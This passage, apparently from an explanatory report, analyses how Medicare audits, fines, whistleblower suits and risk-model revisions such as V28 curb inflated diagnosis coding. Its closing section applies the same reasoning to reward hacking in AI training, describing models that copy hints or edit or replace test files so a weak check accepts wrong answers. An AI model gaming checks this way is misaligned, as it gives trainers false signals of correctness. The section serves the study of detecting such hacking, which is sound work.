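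Suppose a stay pays $6,000 and costs the hospital $4,000. The hospital earns $2,000 if it keeps the payment and loses $4,000 if Medicare reclaims it, so the admission is profitable on average only if the chance of losing the payment is below one third. That chance was usually far lower, so hospitals had reason to continue most profitable admissions, and they did. In Shi's model, hospitals admit patients until one more is barely worthwhile, and a small expected loss is enough to change the decision for patients near that point.

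The return of $24 to $29 is therefore a poor predictor of the return on audits of false codes. A false code takes no effort to write, and a provider can respond to an audit by making the chart match the code. An unnecessary admission leaves a claim that Medicare can count, so Shi could see admissions fall. A count of diagnosis codes after an audit would not show whether a drop meant fewer false codes or fewer true ones.

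The programme also shows how hard it can be for a payer to keep auditing. Providers who doubted that heavy auditing would last were right. Hospitals complained, and by 2015 Medicare had paused the audits to review the complaints.

### How Medicare checks insurers' diagnoses

Medicare's audits of private insurers, which CMS calls risk adjustment data validation, directly target false codes. For a given contract and year, CMS samples members and looks at the diagnoses that raised the payment for each. The insurer must send charts to support those diagnoses. If the charts do not support one, the reviewer removes it, recalculates the member's risk score and works out how much Medicare overpaid.

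The amount the insurer then owes depends on whether CMS may extrapolate, which means applying the error found in the sample to all the payments the sample was drawn from. In an invented example, reviewers check 200 of a plan's 50,000 members and find overpayments of $60,000, an average of $300 per member checked. The insurer repays $60,000 without extrapolation, or $15 million with it, which is $300 for each of the 50,000 members.

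The average from 200 members is only an estimate, because another 200 would have given a somewhat different figure. If overpayments vary between members with a standard deviation of $1,200, the standard error of the average is $1,200 divided by the square root of 200, or about $85. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from about $160 to $440. An auditor who wants to be fairly sure of not overcharging can claim the low end, which comes to $8 million for the plan. Checking 800 members halves the standard error and raises the low end to about $230, or $11.5 million, so a payer that can extrapolate has a reason to pay for larger samples. A trainer who checks a sample of an AI model's responses can use the same arithmetic.

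Extrapolation greatly changes the insurer's incentive. Without it, the insurer in the example repays only for the sample and keeps 99.6 percent of the overpayment even when CMS audits the plan. But even with extrapolation, an audited insurer repays only what it should not have received. If CMS audited one plan in ten and added no penalty, insurers would on average keep nine tenths of the overpayments.

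### The dispute over traditional Medicare's errors

In 2023, CMS issued a rule that let it extrapolate audit results from a sample of members to a whole plan, Becker's reports in *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule*. The rule also dropped the "fee-for-service adjuster", an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's records. Insurers care about the adjuster because CMS uses those records to set the price of each diagnosis.

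An example shows their argument. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have a diabetes code, but only 90 have the disease. Each of the 90 costs $3,000 more than other people, and the other 10 cost nothing extra. The average extra cost per person with the code is $2,700, so Medicare pays insurers that amount for it. A private plan with the same 100 codes and the same 10 errors receives $270,000, exactly the extra cost of its 90 real cases. If auditors then reclaim $27,000 for the 10 unsupported codes, the plan has too little left to cover the 90 real cases. With an adjuster, CMS would reclaim money only for errors beyond the 10 percent found in traditional Medicare.

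The argument is sound but incomplete, because doctors in traditional Medicare also leave out diagnoses that their patients have. These omissions raise what Medicare pays to a plan that codes fully. An adjuster that accounted for the false codes in traditional Medicare but not the missing ones would lead Medicare to overpay insurers.

Humana, one of the largest of them, challenged the rule in a federal court in Texas and won on 25 September 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025), the judge struck the rule down on procedural grounds. The reasons CMS gave in 2023 for dropping the adjuster were not a "logical outgrowth" of those it gave when it first proposed the change in 2018, so the public had never had a proper chance to comment on them. The ruling did not settle whether an adjuster is fair.

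The ruling came while audits were under way. CMS had begun auditing 2018 payments only in November 2024, while the inspector general had already completed some audits for 2018 and 2019 using extrapolation (Mintz, 2025). Insurers that had taken steps to repay the extrapolated sums had done so under a rule that the court had now voided. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* reports that CMS had to continue its audits of 2019 payments, which covered about 550 contracts, without extrapolation and with the adjuster.

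The government appealed. Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al v. Kennedy et al* describes the case as affecting billions of dollars in overpayments. The government's *Defendants Opening Brief* (2026) argues that the law requires only the final rule, not the reasoning behind it, to grow out of the proposal, and that the 2018 proposal gave sufficient notice. Humana filed its *Plaintiffs Response Brief* (2026) in May, and the government filed its *Reply Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, Pulham and Shaw, 2026) on 24 June.

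### The proposal of November 2026

CMS's *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare*, published early in 2026, asked the public for ideas on fighting fraud. The resulting proposal, dated 16 November 2026, includes changes to the validation audits. CMS estimates that these changes could bring in an average of about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until 19 January 2027.

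An estimate that large is hard to justify unless CMS extrapolates or reviews vastly more charts. If CMS checked 200 members in each of 550 contracts and collected only for those members, it would need to recover about $82,000 per member to reach the estimate. In MedPAC's example, Medicare paid $11,630 for a year of cover for an 80-year-old with diabetes and vascular disease. A new rule with a new comment period could fix the fault the Texas judge found, whatever the appeal court decides, but insurers could still challenge its substance.

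Even if audits recovered $9 billion a year, that would be less than half of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding in 2026. The two figures measure different things, and part of the gap probably consists of true diagnoses. Validation audits cannot reclaim money paid for those and are not meant to. The remedy for more complete coding of true diagnoses is to pay less for a diagnosis or to cut every plan's score.

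CMS expects the whole proposal to save $90 billion over ten years (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*). The collections from insurers may account for much of this total, since $9 billion a year for ten years would also be $90 billion.

### What a supported diagnosis proves

In September 2026 the inspector general found that two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, had often exaggerated how ill their members were. Pifer Parduhn reports that the $180 million in overpayments dated back to 2020, so the finding came about six years after Medicare began paying the money.

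In July UnitedHealth released the results of an external review of HouseCalls, its programme of home visits to older members. Critics accuse HouseCalls of producing exaggerated diagnoses that raise Medicare's payments. The review found that medical records supported almost 97 percent of the diagnoses from the visits, according to Parduhn's *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* (2026), and the company said this vindicated the programme.

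Both findings can be right, because they cover different years and different sets of diagnoses. An auditor who concentrates on the codes most likely to be wrong will also find a higher error rate than one who checks them all, and Mintz describes many of the inspector general's recent audits as targeted.

The larger difficulty is that a diagnosis can count as "supported" when the only record of it was written on the insurer's behalf. Suppose a nurse sent by an insurer tests the blood flow in a member's legs, gets a borderline result and writes "vascular disease" in the notes. The insurer reports the diagnosis, which in MedPAC's example was worth $3,620 a year. If a reviewer accepts the nurse's notes as the supporting record, the diagnosis passes whether or not the member has the disease. A record from a doctor unconnected with the visit, a laboratory result, or treatment the member later received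 would be much stronger evidence of the disease.

A chart review can still catch codes that nobody documented, codes for illnesses that the patient had years ago, and errors in turning notes into codes. These are probably the easiest kinds of false coding, because they need only a change to the claim. To get a false code past the review, an insurer or hospital has to get a clinician to write something untrue, and some clinicians will refuse. But the students in the laboratory experiment switched to misreports that the audit could not detect, and a provider can do the same by putting the exaggeration in the chart.

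A perfect score in a validation audit would not show that Medicare had paid the right amount. The private plan in the earlier diabetes example recorded every case correctly, so it would score 100 percent, but Medicare would still overpay it.

### Random and targeted selection

A payer that audits only suspicious records cannot tell how common errors are overall. In the recovery audits, 43 percent of the hospital claims reviewed in 2011 had been overpaid or underpaid. The audit firms reviewed those claims because their software had flagged them, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for all hospital claims. According to a CMS estimate that Shi cites, unnecessary or improperly billed care accounts for up to 13 percent of Medicare spending.

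Medicare estimates its overall error rate through its Comprehensive Error Rate Testing programme, which compares a random sample of claims with the charts each year. Since every type of claim can enter the sample, the result can show whether errors are becoming more or less common. The rate does not measure fraud, because the programme counts a claim as an error if the provider fails to send enough documentation, even if the patient needed and received the care, and counts a false claim as correct if the chart is convincing.

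Random selection is an expensive way to recover money because most records are fine. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranks private contracts by added diagnoses and simulates audits of those near the top. In a hypothetical example, ten contracts each receive $1 billion, and the unsupported share of payments is 10 percent in two of them and 2 percent in the other eight. A payer that can audit two contracts and extrapolate the results would recover an average of $72 million by choosing at random. If it used a ranking instead, it would recover $200 million if the two worst contracts were at the top, and $120 million if only one of them was in the top two.

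The ranking has weaknesses. A contract can rank high because its doctors look harder for real illness. The audit will then find little, and an honest insurer will bear the expense. Insurers who learn how CMS ranks them can add diagnoses to just below the level that attracts an audit. Chilean officials responded to targeting in a similar way, holding fewer auctions after auditors had concentrated on auctions. The eight contracts with lower error rates would also have no reason to fear an audit, although in the example they account for $160 million of the $360 million in unsupported payments.

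A payer can combine targeted and random audits by spending most of its audit budget on suspicious contracts and the rest on a random sample. The random sample lets the payer measure the overall error rate, gives every insurer some chance of an audit, and shows whether errors have moved to places the ranking does not cover. The auditor must keep the two sets of results separate, because an error rate from a targeted sample can be extrapolated only to the group of payments it was drawn from, not to the whole plan.

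The choice also affects honest providers. Even with software to guide them, the recovery audit firms found nothing wrong in more than half of their reviews, and each of those reviews took up hospital staff time. The firms earned no fee from a review that found no error, so they had a reason to choose claims carefully, but also to see errors in doubtful cases. The second incentive may be why Medicare calculated the fee after appeals.

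### Fines in Germany and in poorer countries

Germany added a fine to repayment, set at 10 percent of the overcharge with a minimum of €300. The fine is proportionally much heavier for small overcharges than for large ones, which cost insurers most. A hospital caught overcharging by €300 repays that amount and pays another €300, so the practice stops being profitable once insurers catch half of such bills. For overcharges of €600, they would have to catch two thirds. Above €3,000 the minimum no longer matters, and they would have to catch 91 percent, close to the 100 percent needed with repayment alone.

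The reform may deter more than this arithmetic implies, since a fine greatly reduced lying among the laboratory students even when lying still earned more on average. But a German hospital can also owe €300 just because its doctor and the insurer's reviewer read an ambiguous chart differently.

A review of schemes that pay clinics for results in poorer countries found that 61 percent audited the records, but only 5 percent of all the schemes linked audits to penalties. The true share with some consequence could be higher, because a scheme may withhold the bonus for a service that never took place without calling this a penalty. Where clinics are short of money, fines may lead to worse care for patients. Still, audits without penalties can correct the payer's totals but are unlikely to make clinics report more honestly the next year.

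### Whistleblowers

An insider can expose false entries that a chart review cannot detect. For example, a nurse whose manager told her to record illnesses that patients did not have knows that the chart is false, and may be able to show that this was deliberate.

Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Even without the penalties, fraud stops being profitable on average once the chance of paying triple damages reaches one third.

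Jetson Leder-Luis's 2023 work, which Shi cites, found that whistleblower lawsuits over fraudulent public spending deterred about seven dollars of later spending for every dollar in settlements. Shi found a similar ratio for recovery audits, which deterred roughly eight dollars of admissions for every dollar they reclaimed. The similarity is partly luck, since the two programmes deal with different conduct and a settlement can exceed the original loss. In both cases, though, counting only the recovered money would have greatly undervalued enforcement.

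Whistleblowers are more likely to sue when the fraud is large and the evidence is strong, so an additional lawsuit may well deter less than the average one. Lawsuits also depend on an insider who knows the records are false and will risk a career to say so. They do little to prevent the honest mistakes and generous readings of charts that make up much of the inflation in coded records.

The November 2026 proposal would require private insurers to report suspected fraud by doctors and other providers to CMS, which would add another source of tips (National Community Pharmacists Association, *CMS issues proposed rule on program integrity for Medicare, MA, Medicaid, CHIP*, 2026). This should work best for fraud that costs the insurer money, such as bills for visits that never happened. An insurer has much less reason to report a doctor who exaggerates diagnoses, because those diagnoses raise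 the insurer's payment from Medicare.

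## Which changes to the measure reduced inflation?

Besides auditing records for violations of the payment formula's rules, a payer can change the formula so that it pays less for inflated records. Medicare has done this in several ways, with uneven results.

### Cutting every score by the same percentage

Since 2010 the law has required CMS to cut private plans' risk scores to offset their heavier coding. According to MedPAC, the cut was 3.41 percent from 2010 to 2013, about 4.9 percent in 2014 and about 5.9 percent from 2018. CMS may cut scores by more than the legal minimum but never has.

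If an insurer inflates its scores by a share i, and Medicare cuts all scores by a share c, the insurer receives

(1 + i)(1 − c)

times the correct payment. Take two invented insurers that should each receive $1 billion. Insurer A inflates its scores by 3 percent and Insurer B by 12 percent, and Medicare cuts both by 6 percent.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $2,000 million |
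| Payment without the cut | $1,030 million | $1,120 million | $2,150 million |
| Payment with the cut | $968 million | $1,053 million | $2,021 million |
| Remaining error | −$32 million | +$53 million | +$21 million |

The cut removes $129 million of the $150 million excess, but it underpays insurer A, which hardly inflates, and still overpays insurer B. A 7 percent cut would make the total almost exactly right but leave insurer A $42 million short and insurer B $42 million over. The cut also does little to discourage coding, because a diagnosis worth $1,000 before a 6 percent cut is still worth $940 afterward.

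Real insurers differ at least as much as these two. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans that coded so lightly that they lost more from the cut than they gained from coding. Eight organisations had scores more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare's.

The cut also did not stop coding from growing. Correa and Patil report in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that the excess left after the cut rose from 4 percent in 2018 and 2019 to about 10 percent in 2022 and 2023. They describe this as insurers adapting to the cut. But private plans' scores were already growing faster than traditional Medicare's in 2008, before any cut, so the cut may have had no effect on the trend.

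Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, accepts that a cut tailored to each insurer would be better but thinks it would be hard to design. Setting the cut below average inflation only makes payments less accurate on average. A flat cut also creates no paperwork. MedPAC calculates that fully offsetting the inflation in 2026 would have required a 9.3 percent cut. It would rather remove the causes of heavy coding first, then offset what remains with either a flat cut or a tiered one that is larger for the insurers that code most heavily. Congress and CMS have not adopted the tiered cut, which would depend on a reliable estimate of heavy coding for each insurer. MedPAC's method can count real illness as heavy coding.

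### Dropping codes and equalising their prices

A diagnosis can predict costs well and still be a poor basis for payment if insurers can easily add it. Geruso and Layton proposed that Medicare consider both properties when it sets the price of a diagnosis. CMS did something similar in its revised risk model, V28, which it phased in from 2024 to 2026.

The formula no longer includes some codes, such as the one for angina, a chest pain that often accompanies high blood pressure. MedPAC had found that angina was reported 2.5 times as often in the fifth of private contracts with the heaviest coding as in traditional Medicare.

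CMS could not drop diabetes so easily, because it is common and expensive. Plans seemed to be inflating its severity. Private plans reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did, and complicated diabetes far more often. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* reports that among new members in Los Angeles County in 2019, the adjusted share with a code for complicated diabetes ranged from 13 to 18 percent across private plans' contracts. V28 pays the same for diabetes with or without complications, so an insurer gains nothing by coding an uncomplicated case as complicated.

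A single price for diabetes with and without complications is less accurate than separate prices. Suppose diabetes adds $1,000 a year to a person's costs without complications and $3,000 with them, and traditional Medicare has equal numbers of each. The single price would be $2,000. An insurer would lose $1,000 on every member with real complications and make $1,000 on every mild case, which would give it a new reason to attract the mild cases.

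The best evidence on V28 comes from *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year* (Johnson, 2026), which calculated 2024 risk scores under both V28 and the old model. V28 halved the estimated coding gap, lowering it by 8.8 percentage points. It determined only a third of each payment that year, but Medicare still paid about $10 billion less than it would have under the old model alone. Kronick and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, similarly estimated that V28 would have lowered the gap by 7.3 percentage points in 2021.

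Unlike a flat cut, V28 reduced the differences between most insurers. The gap fell by an average of 11.5 points at organisations that had been 20 to 25 percent above traditional Medicare, and by 5.5 points at those that had been 10 to 15 percent above. But it also fell by 7.9 points at organisations that had been only 0 to 5 percent above, which had about 9 percent of the members in the analysis. This put them below traditional Medicare's level on average, even before the 5.9 percent cut. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist* reports that several MedPAC commissioners called V28 a blunt tool that penalises smaller or more compliant insurers along with aggressive ones, and the drop at these organisations supports that criticism.

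Much of the difference in coding remains. Johnson looked at the ten conditions that had contributed most to the gap and found that the codes V28 kept accounted for 70 percent of the difference in coding rates for these conditions. Of the codes it kept, 29 made up 52 percent of the total. These 29 mainly concern diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and severe obesity, which a payer can hardly ignore if it wants to pay more for sick people.

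### How insurers responded to the new model

Johnson applied the two models to the same diagnoses, recorded in 2023, so any difference in the results comes from the models and not from the patients or their records. But the comparison mostly shows the new formula's effect on a given set of records, and gives little evidence of how insurers will code once they have adjusted to it. MedPAC's figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections, which assume that the gap under the old model would have kept growing by 0.7 points a year, as it did from 2023 to 2024.

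An earlier revision is a reason for caution. Between 2014 and 2016, CMS phased in a model that left out some of the diagnoses private plans coded most heavily. This lowered the gap by about 2.5 points, but by 2023 the gap had grown to 17 percent. Correa and Patil report that companies already sell training, coding manuals and AI software for raising scores under V28.

Insurers' warnings that lower payments would hurt members have so far proved mostly wrong. MedPAC found that payments to plans for extra benefits reached a record average of $222 per member per month in 2026, because plans had adjusted their bids. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that supports tighter payment rules, says that plans absorbed more than three quarters of the lost revenue and left benefits and premiums largely unchanged. But some insurers blamed V28 when they scaled back their plans, according to KFF's *Medicare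 Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*.

### Diagnoses that come from no recorded visit

A payer can also restrict where a diagnosis may come from. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) excludes, from 2027, any diagnosis that an insurer finds by searching charts and does not link to a record of a visit. CMS projects that the rule will lower payments by 1.53 percent. The reduction would have been 1.78 percent without an exception for people who switch insurers.

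Nobody can yet measure the effect, and Fiedler expects it to be smaller than CMS does. Diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews raised average scores by about 1.8 percent in 2021, so CMS seems to assume that insurers will recover hardly any of them. Yet fewer than 0.1 percent of members have an unlinked chart review but no recorded visit that year, so insurers can probably find a visit to link to in most cases. Some insurers already link nearly all their reviews. Insurers can also have a clinician record the diagnosis again at a later home visit. If they recover most diagnoses in these ways, the main result will be extra administrative work, which taxpayers and members will partly pay for.

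The insurers' association, AHIP (2026), supported limits on unlinked reviews but objected to their combined effect with the other proposals, which included recalculating the risk model from newer data. CMS then postponed the new model to give insurers more time to adjust to V28. Fiedler had added up CMS's own projections for the draft rules and estimated that the coding gap would fall by 2.4 points in 2027. The same calculation for the final rules gives a fall of only 0.15 points, because CMS expects coding to raise scores by another 2.5 percent. Most of the 4 percent excess that MedPAC projects for 2026 would therefore remain.

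In 2016 MedPAC recommended a broader change that is still only a proposal, which is to ignore diagnoses that appear only in health risk assessments. Insurers often carry out these assessments in members' homes. Arnold Ventures cites MedPAC's finding that the assessments and chart reviews together account for about half of the coding gap. Ignoring these diagnoses could leave some real illnesses uncounted, especially among people who seldom see a doctor.

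MedPAC also recommended using two years of diagnoses instead of one. Currently, if a doctor in traditional Medicare records a patient's heart failure one year and forgets to the next, the patient's score drops. Using two years of records would prevent that drop, raising traditional Medicare's scores closer to those of private plans that report the illness every year. Unlike dropping codes, which discards information, this change makes the records more complete.

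### More documentation for the most expensive codes

In October 2007 Medicare made it harder for hospitals to justify a higher-paying DRG. Until then, a chronic illness such as kidney disease counted as a complication. Afterwards, the chart generally had to show a new acute illness or a flare-up of the chronic one. Among patients treated in 2006, 77.7 percent had a complication under the old criteria and 40.3 percent under the new ones.

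That drop reflects a change of definition, so it doesn't show that hospitals became more honest. *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016) tested this better by checking whether hospitals coded more patients at the top level when the payment for that level rose. Before the reform, they did. After it, through the end of the data in 2009, higher payment was associated with slightly fewer top codes, though the result was only borderline statistically significant.

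One explanation is that the work of documenting a top code had become a bigger obstacle than the price. Electronic medical records make detailed documentation easier, so the three economists tested this by comparing hospitals that already had them with hospitals that did not. After the reform, top codes rose by 2.0 percentage points more at the hospitals with electronic records. The difference was 2.67 points for patients who did not have surgery. For surgical patients, the change was 1.87 points lower at the hospitals with electronic records, perhaps because surgeons use these systems less.

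Electronic records might help staff find true complications or write convincing false ones, and another result favours the first explanation. When Medicare stopped paying extra for preventable conditions acquired in hospital, hospitals with electronic records reported more of them and entered fewer inconclusive answers about whether a condition was present on admission. A hospital using its software only to increase revenue would have done the opposite, at least in the short run.

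The documentation rule seems to have weakened the link between price and coding, but it also meant that two hospitals with identical patients could receive different payments because one had better software. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that Medicare would pay an extra $1.03 billion a year if every hospital coded like the early adopters of electronic records, even though the reform was meant to leave total spending unchanged. The rule probably restrained coding less as electronic records spread. Crespin and colleagues found a rise in top-severity discharges that took place entirely under the stricter rules.

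### A time lag that hospitals exploited

Medicare pays hospitals extra for unusually expensive patients, so that they do not turn such patients away. The loophole in these "outlier payments" came from the way Medicare estimated costs. It took the hospital's list price for everything the patient received and multiplied it by the hospital's ratio of costs to list prices. If C is the bill at list prices, r the ratio, D the DRG payment and T a fixed threshold, the outlier payment is

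0.8 × (rC − D − T)

whenever the amount in brackets is positive.

The ratio came from accounts that were three or four years old. Suppose a stay costs a hospital $25,000 and has a list price of $50,000, so the ratio is 0.5. With a DRG payment of $10,000 and a threshold of $20,000, Medicare pays nothing extra. The hospital then raises all its list prices by 60 percent, so the bill becomes $80,000. Medicare still applies the ratio of 0.5, estimates the cost at $40,000 and pays an extra $8,000. With an up-to-date ratio of 0.3125, it would have estimated the cost at $25,000 and paid nothing extra.

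Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny (2024), in *Turbocharging Profits?*, flagged 180 hospitals where both list prices and simulated outlier payments had grown exceptionally fast. They estimate that hospitals gained more than $3 billion this way between 1998 and 2003. At its peak in 2002, the practice raised Medicare's effective payment rates for these hospitals by 22 percent. For-profit hospitals were heavily over-represented, and hardly any government hospitals took part.

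When Medicare proposed hospital-specific ratios in 1988, commenters warned that hospitals could manipulate their list prices. Officials replied that the ratios would eventually catch up and that Medicare could raise the threshold if prices accelerated (Gupta, La Forgia and Sacarny, 2025, *Appendix To: Turbocharging Profits?*). They raised it from $9,700 in 1997 to $33,560 in 2003, but total payments stayed above target.

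Like the flat cut in risk scores, the higher threshold took money from providers that had not inflated anything. For a patient who actually cost $50,000 to treat, with a DRG payment of $10,000, the outlier payment would have been $24,240 under the 1997 threshold and $5,152 under the 2003 one. Only a hospital that exploited the loophole could make up the difference, by raising its list prices again.

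In August and October 2003 CMS changed the rule to use more recent accounts for the ratio, and gave itself the power to recalculate payments later and recover any excess. Outlier payments dropped sharply in 2004. At the hospital with the most extreme growth, a non-profit in New Jersey, the share of patients above the threshold rose from 5.3 percent in 1997 to 22.0 percent in 2003, then fell to 6.6 percent in 2004.

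Hospitals also faced pressure from outside the new rule. An analyst's report and a whistleblower lawsuit had exposed the practice in late 2002, and the government later sued dozens of hospitals. The largest offender, the for-profit chain Tenet, paid $788 million to settle the allegations about outlier payments. But the share at the New Jersey hospital peaked in 2003, after the exposure, and fell only after the formula changed. The rule is also a likely cause because raising list prices earns a hospital little if the ratio soon falls to match.

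Closing the loophole may have harmed patients, because non-profit hospitals had spent most of the extra money on running the hospital, and their death rates had fallen by about 3 percent. Death rates did not change at for-profit hospitals, which had moved the money to their parent companies.

### Payment steps

A sharp step in the price creates a similar opportunity, as with German birth weights. A payer could spread the €13,400 difference at 1,500 grams over the 375 grams between the midpoints of the two weight classes, or about €36 a gram. Understating a baby's weight by 20 grams would then earn about €700.

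The birth-weight studies did not test a sliding payment scale, which would still reward understating weights. When payment changes in steps, recording a weight a few grams too low raises the payment only for babies just above a threshold. On a sliding scale, it raises the payment slightly for every baby, and a larger understatement always raises it more. A sliding scale should work best where staff are willing to understate a weight by a few grams but not by a few hundred.

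### Paying on a second record

If a provider can inflate its own records, the payer can base payment on records from another source. CMS partly did this for nursing homes by rating their staffing from payroll records instead of the homes' own summaries. The homes still submit the payroll data, but false entries are harder to maintain because they have to match the wages paid.

*In-kind incentives and health worker performance* (Bernal and Martinez, 2020) reports a randomised trial in El Salvador. In the trial, 38 of 75 community health teams could earn goods such as laptops and air conditioners, worth $650 to $1,000 every six months, for meeting targets in the care of mothers and children. Independent surveyors measured seven of the eleven targets from the teams' own medical records and the other four from interviews with households.

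Bernal and Martinez looked for tampering by comparing how much the incentive seemed to improve four outcomes that appeared in both sources in 33 areas.

| Outcome | Improvement in medical records | Improvement in household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prenatal care within the first 12 weeks | 2.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Postnatal care within a week | 12.1 points | 5.6 points |
| Birth in a health facility | 3.1 points | 0.7 points |
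| Vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella | 5.4 points | 7.5 points |

The records show a larger gain than the survey for three of the four outcomes, but none of the differences between the two sources was statistically significant. The survey covered few families, and its estimate for prenatal care has a standard error of 7.2 points, so the comparison could easily have missed inflation of five or ten points.

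The gap in postnatal care probably has an innocent explanation. At the start, 92 percent of mothers surveyed had received this care, but the medical records showed only 61 percent, partly because they left out visits by community health workers. Teams with an incentive seem to have improved their record-keeping as well as their care. If so, about half of the recorded gain was inflation, even though every new entry was true.

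Bernal and Martinez suggest that teams were less tempted to tamper with records because they knew surveyors would also visit households. The trial can't confirm this, because surveyors visited households in both groups. The prizes were also small and belonged to the clinic, so teams had little reason to cheat.

A second record loses some of its value once payment depends on it, as happened with the infection counts that CMS began to use for penalties. Household surveys are expensive but safer, because the families have nothing to gain. Hospital claims, which revealed falls that nursing homes had not reported, would be cheaper because they already exist.

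### Ranking the changes by strength of evidence

The table starts with the change that has the strongest evidence of reducing inflation or the money it brings in.

| Change | Evidence | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date cost ratios for outlier payments | Sharp fall in payments in the year after the change | Lawsuits and publicity at the same time |
| Dropping inflatable codes and equalising prices (V28) | Coding gap halved when applied to the same diagnoses | Insurers had little time to adapt; less accurate payment for severe illness |
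| Flat cut in risk scores | Lower payments by simple arithmetic | No visible effect on coding; underpays insurers that inflate little |
| Stricter documentation for top codes | Hospitals stopped coding more when the price rose | Only two years of data; favours hospitals with better software |
| Second record from households | No significant sign of tampering in one trial | Small samples; no group without the second record |
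| Excluding unlinked chart reviews | Projection of 1.53 percent lower payments from 2027 | Insurers can probably recover many of the diagnoses |
| Tiered cuts, two years of diagnoses, no credit for home assessments | Proposals only | Effects on coding unknown |

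## When do AI agents learn to satisfy the check and not the task?

Researchers who train an AI model can measure how much of a recorded improvement is real, while health-care payers mostly have to estimate it. The researchers can also fix the flaw in the weak check and repeat the training, but a payer cannot rerun the same year of hospital care.

### Reward can rise while correctness falls

Besides p, the check's acceptance rate and so the average pass-or-fail reward, Moya and colleagues follow q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then

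p(1 − q)

Suppose training raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 and q from 0.1 to 0.5. The share of correct responses falls from 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, while the trainer sees the reward rise by 60 percent.

The small loss is the net result of two larger changes. The check accepts more responses, which adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the share of responses that are correct, where 0.7 is the average of the starting and final values of 1 − q. But a larger share of the accepted responses are hacks, which subtracts 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26, where 0.65 is the average value of p. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever the loss from the shift towards hacks is larger than the gain from wider acceptance.

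### What makes the wrong share grow

Training reinforces every accepted response, so hacks influence each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. The more a model hacks, the more strongly training pushes it to hack. Moya and colleagues call this hack bias.

The other influence, called leakage, depends on what the model learns from its correct responses. Correct programs might tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and hacks shorter still. A model that learns to write shorter programs would then solve more problems correctly, but its rate of hacking would grow even faster. If hacks were longer than correct programs, learning to write shorter programs would favour correct programs over hacks.

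As a formula, let s_G be the direction in which a small adjustment to the model's internal numbers raises the log-probability of correct responses fastest, and let s_H and s_N be the same for hacks and rejected responses. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, leakage, can be positive or negative, but the second, hack bias, is never negative. Strongly negative leakage can stop q from growing. Both terms change as the model changes, so hacking that grows early in training may stop growing later.

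In a simple simulation, the outcome depended on the starting value of q, the frequency of hacks. When q started at 0.1, reward and correctness rose together. When it started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when it started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

### Why the training record does not reveal the hacks

Two trainers could use the same model, prompts, tests and random draws for different purposes. The first needs only programs that pass the tests, while the second needs programs that also work on inputs the tests leave out. The tests give the same scores in both cases, so the updates, later responses and final model are also the same. Some accepted programs are wrong only for the second trainer, but the two training records are identical. A payer faces the same problem when two hospitals with different infection rates send it identical files.

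An alarm that relies on this record must go off equally often whether or not a run contains hacks, so one that catches 90 percent of the runs with hacks also raises a false alarm in 90 percent of the matching runs without them. Even a trainer who knows that hacks exist can't tell from the record which accepted responses are hacks. Moya and colleagues also prove that no automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

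They assume that the check stays fixed and never rejects correct work. Real checks do reject some correct work, which makes total correctness harder to track. If the share of responses that are correct and accepted rises from 40 to 45 percent, while the share that are correct but rejected falls from 10 to 2 percent, total correctness drops from 50 to 47 percent. Their account of how q grows also treats training as smooth, without sampling noise. The argument about the record doesn't rely on either simplification, because the scores depend only on what the check accepts.

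The trainer therefore needs information about correctness from outside the check. An engineer who knows what the tests are for can supply it by reading a program and noticing that it replaces them. Auditing some of the responses can supply it more systematically.

Moya and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. After training, the check accepted 99.4 percent of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The setup made hacking very easy. The prompts supplied the hint, and half of the passing answers the model had first learned from were hacks, so q started at about 0.5.

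### Four other training experiments

Other researchers have used tasks in which hacks were rarer at the start. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turned an arithmetic game into a programming task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong and colleagues) used problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, in one of the two environments it introduced. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used short Python exercises.

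| Setting | Models trained | Weak check | Strong check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-learning: find the rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains | Two copies of one model | Whether the answer labels the listed trains correctly | The same test after renaming the trains |
| Countdown-Code: combine given numbers to reach a target | Eight open models | A test file that the model can edit | Recalculation with the original numbers and target |
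| LeetCode: solve harder programming problems | Qwen3-4B | A test function that the model can replace | The problem's own full tests |
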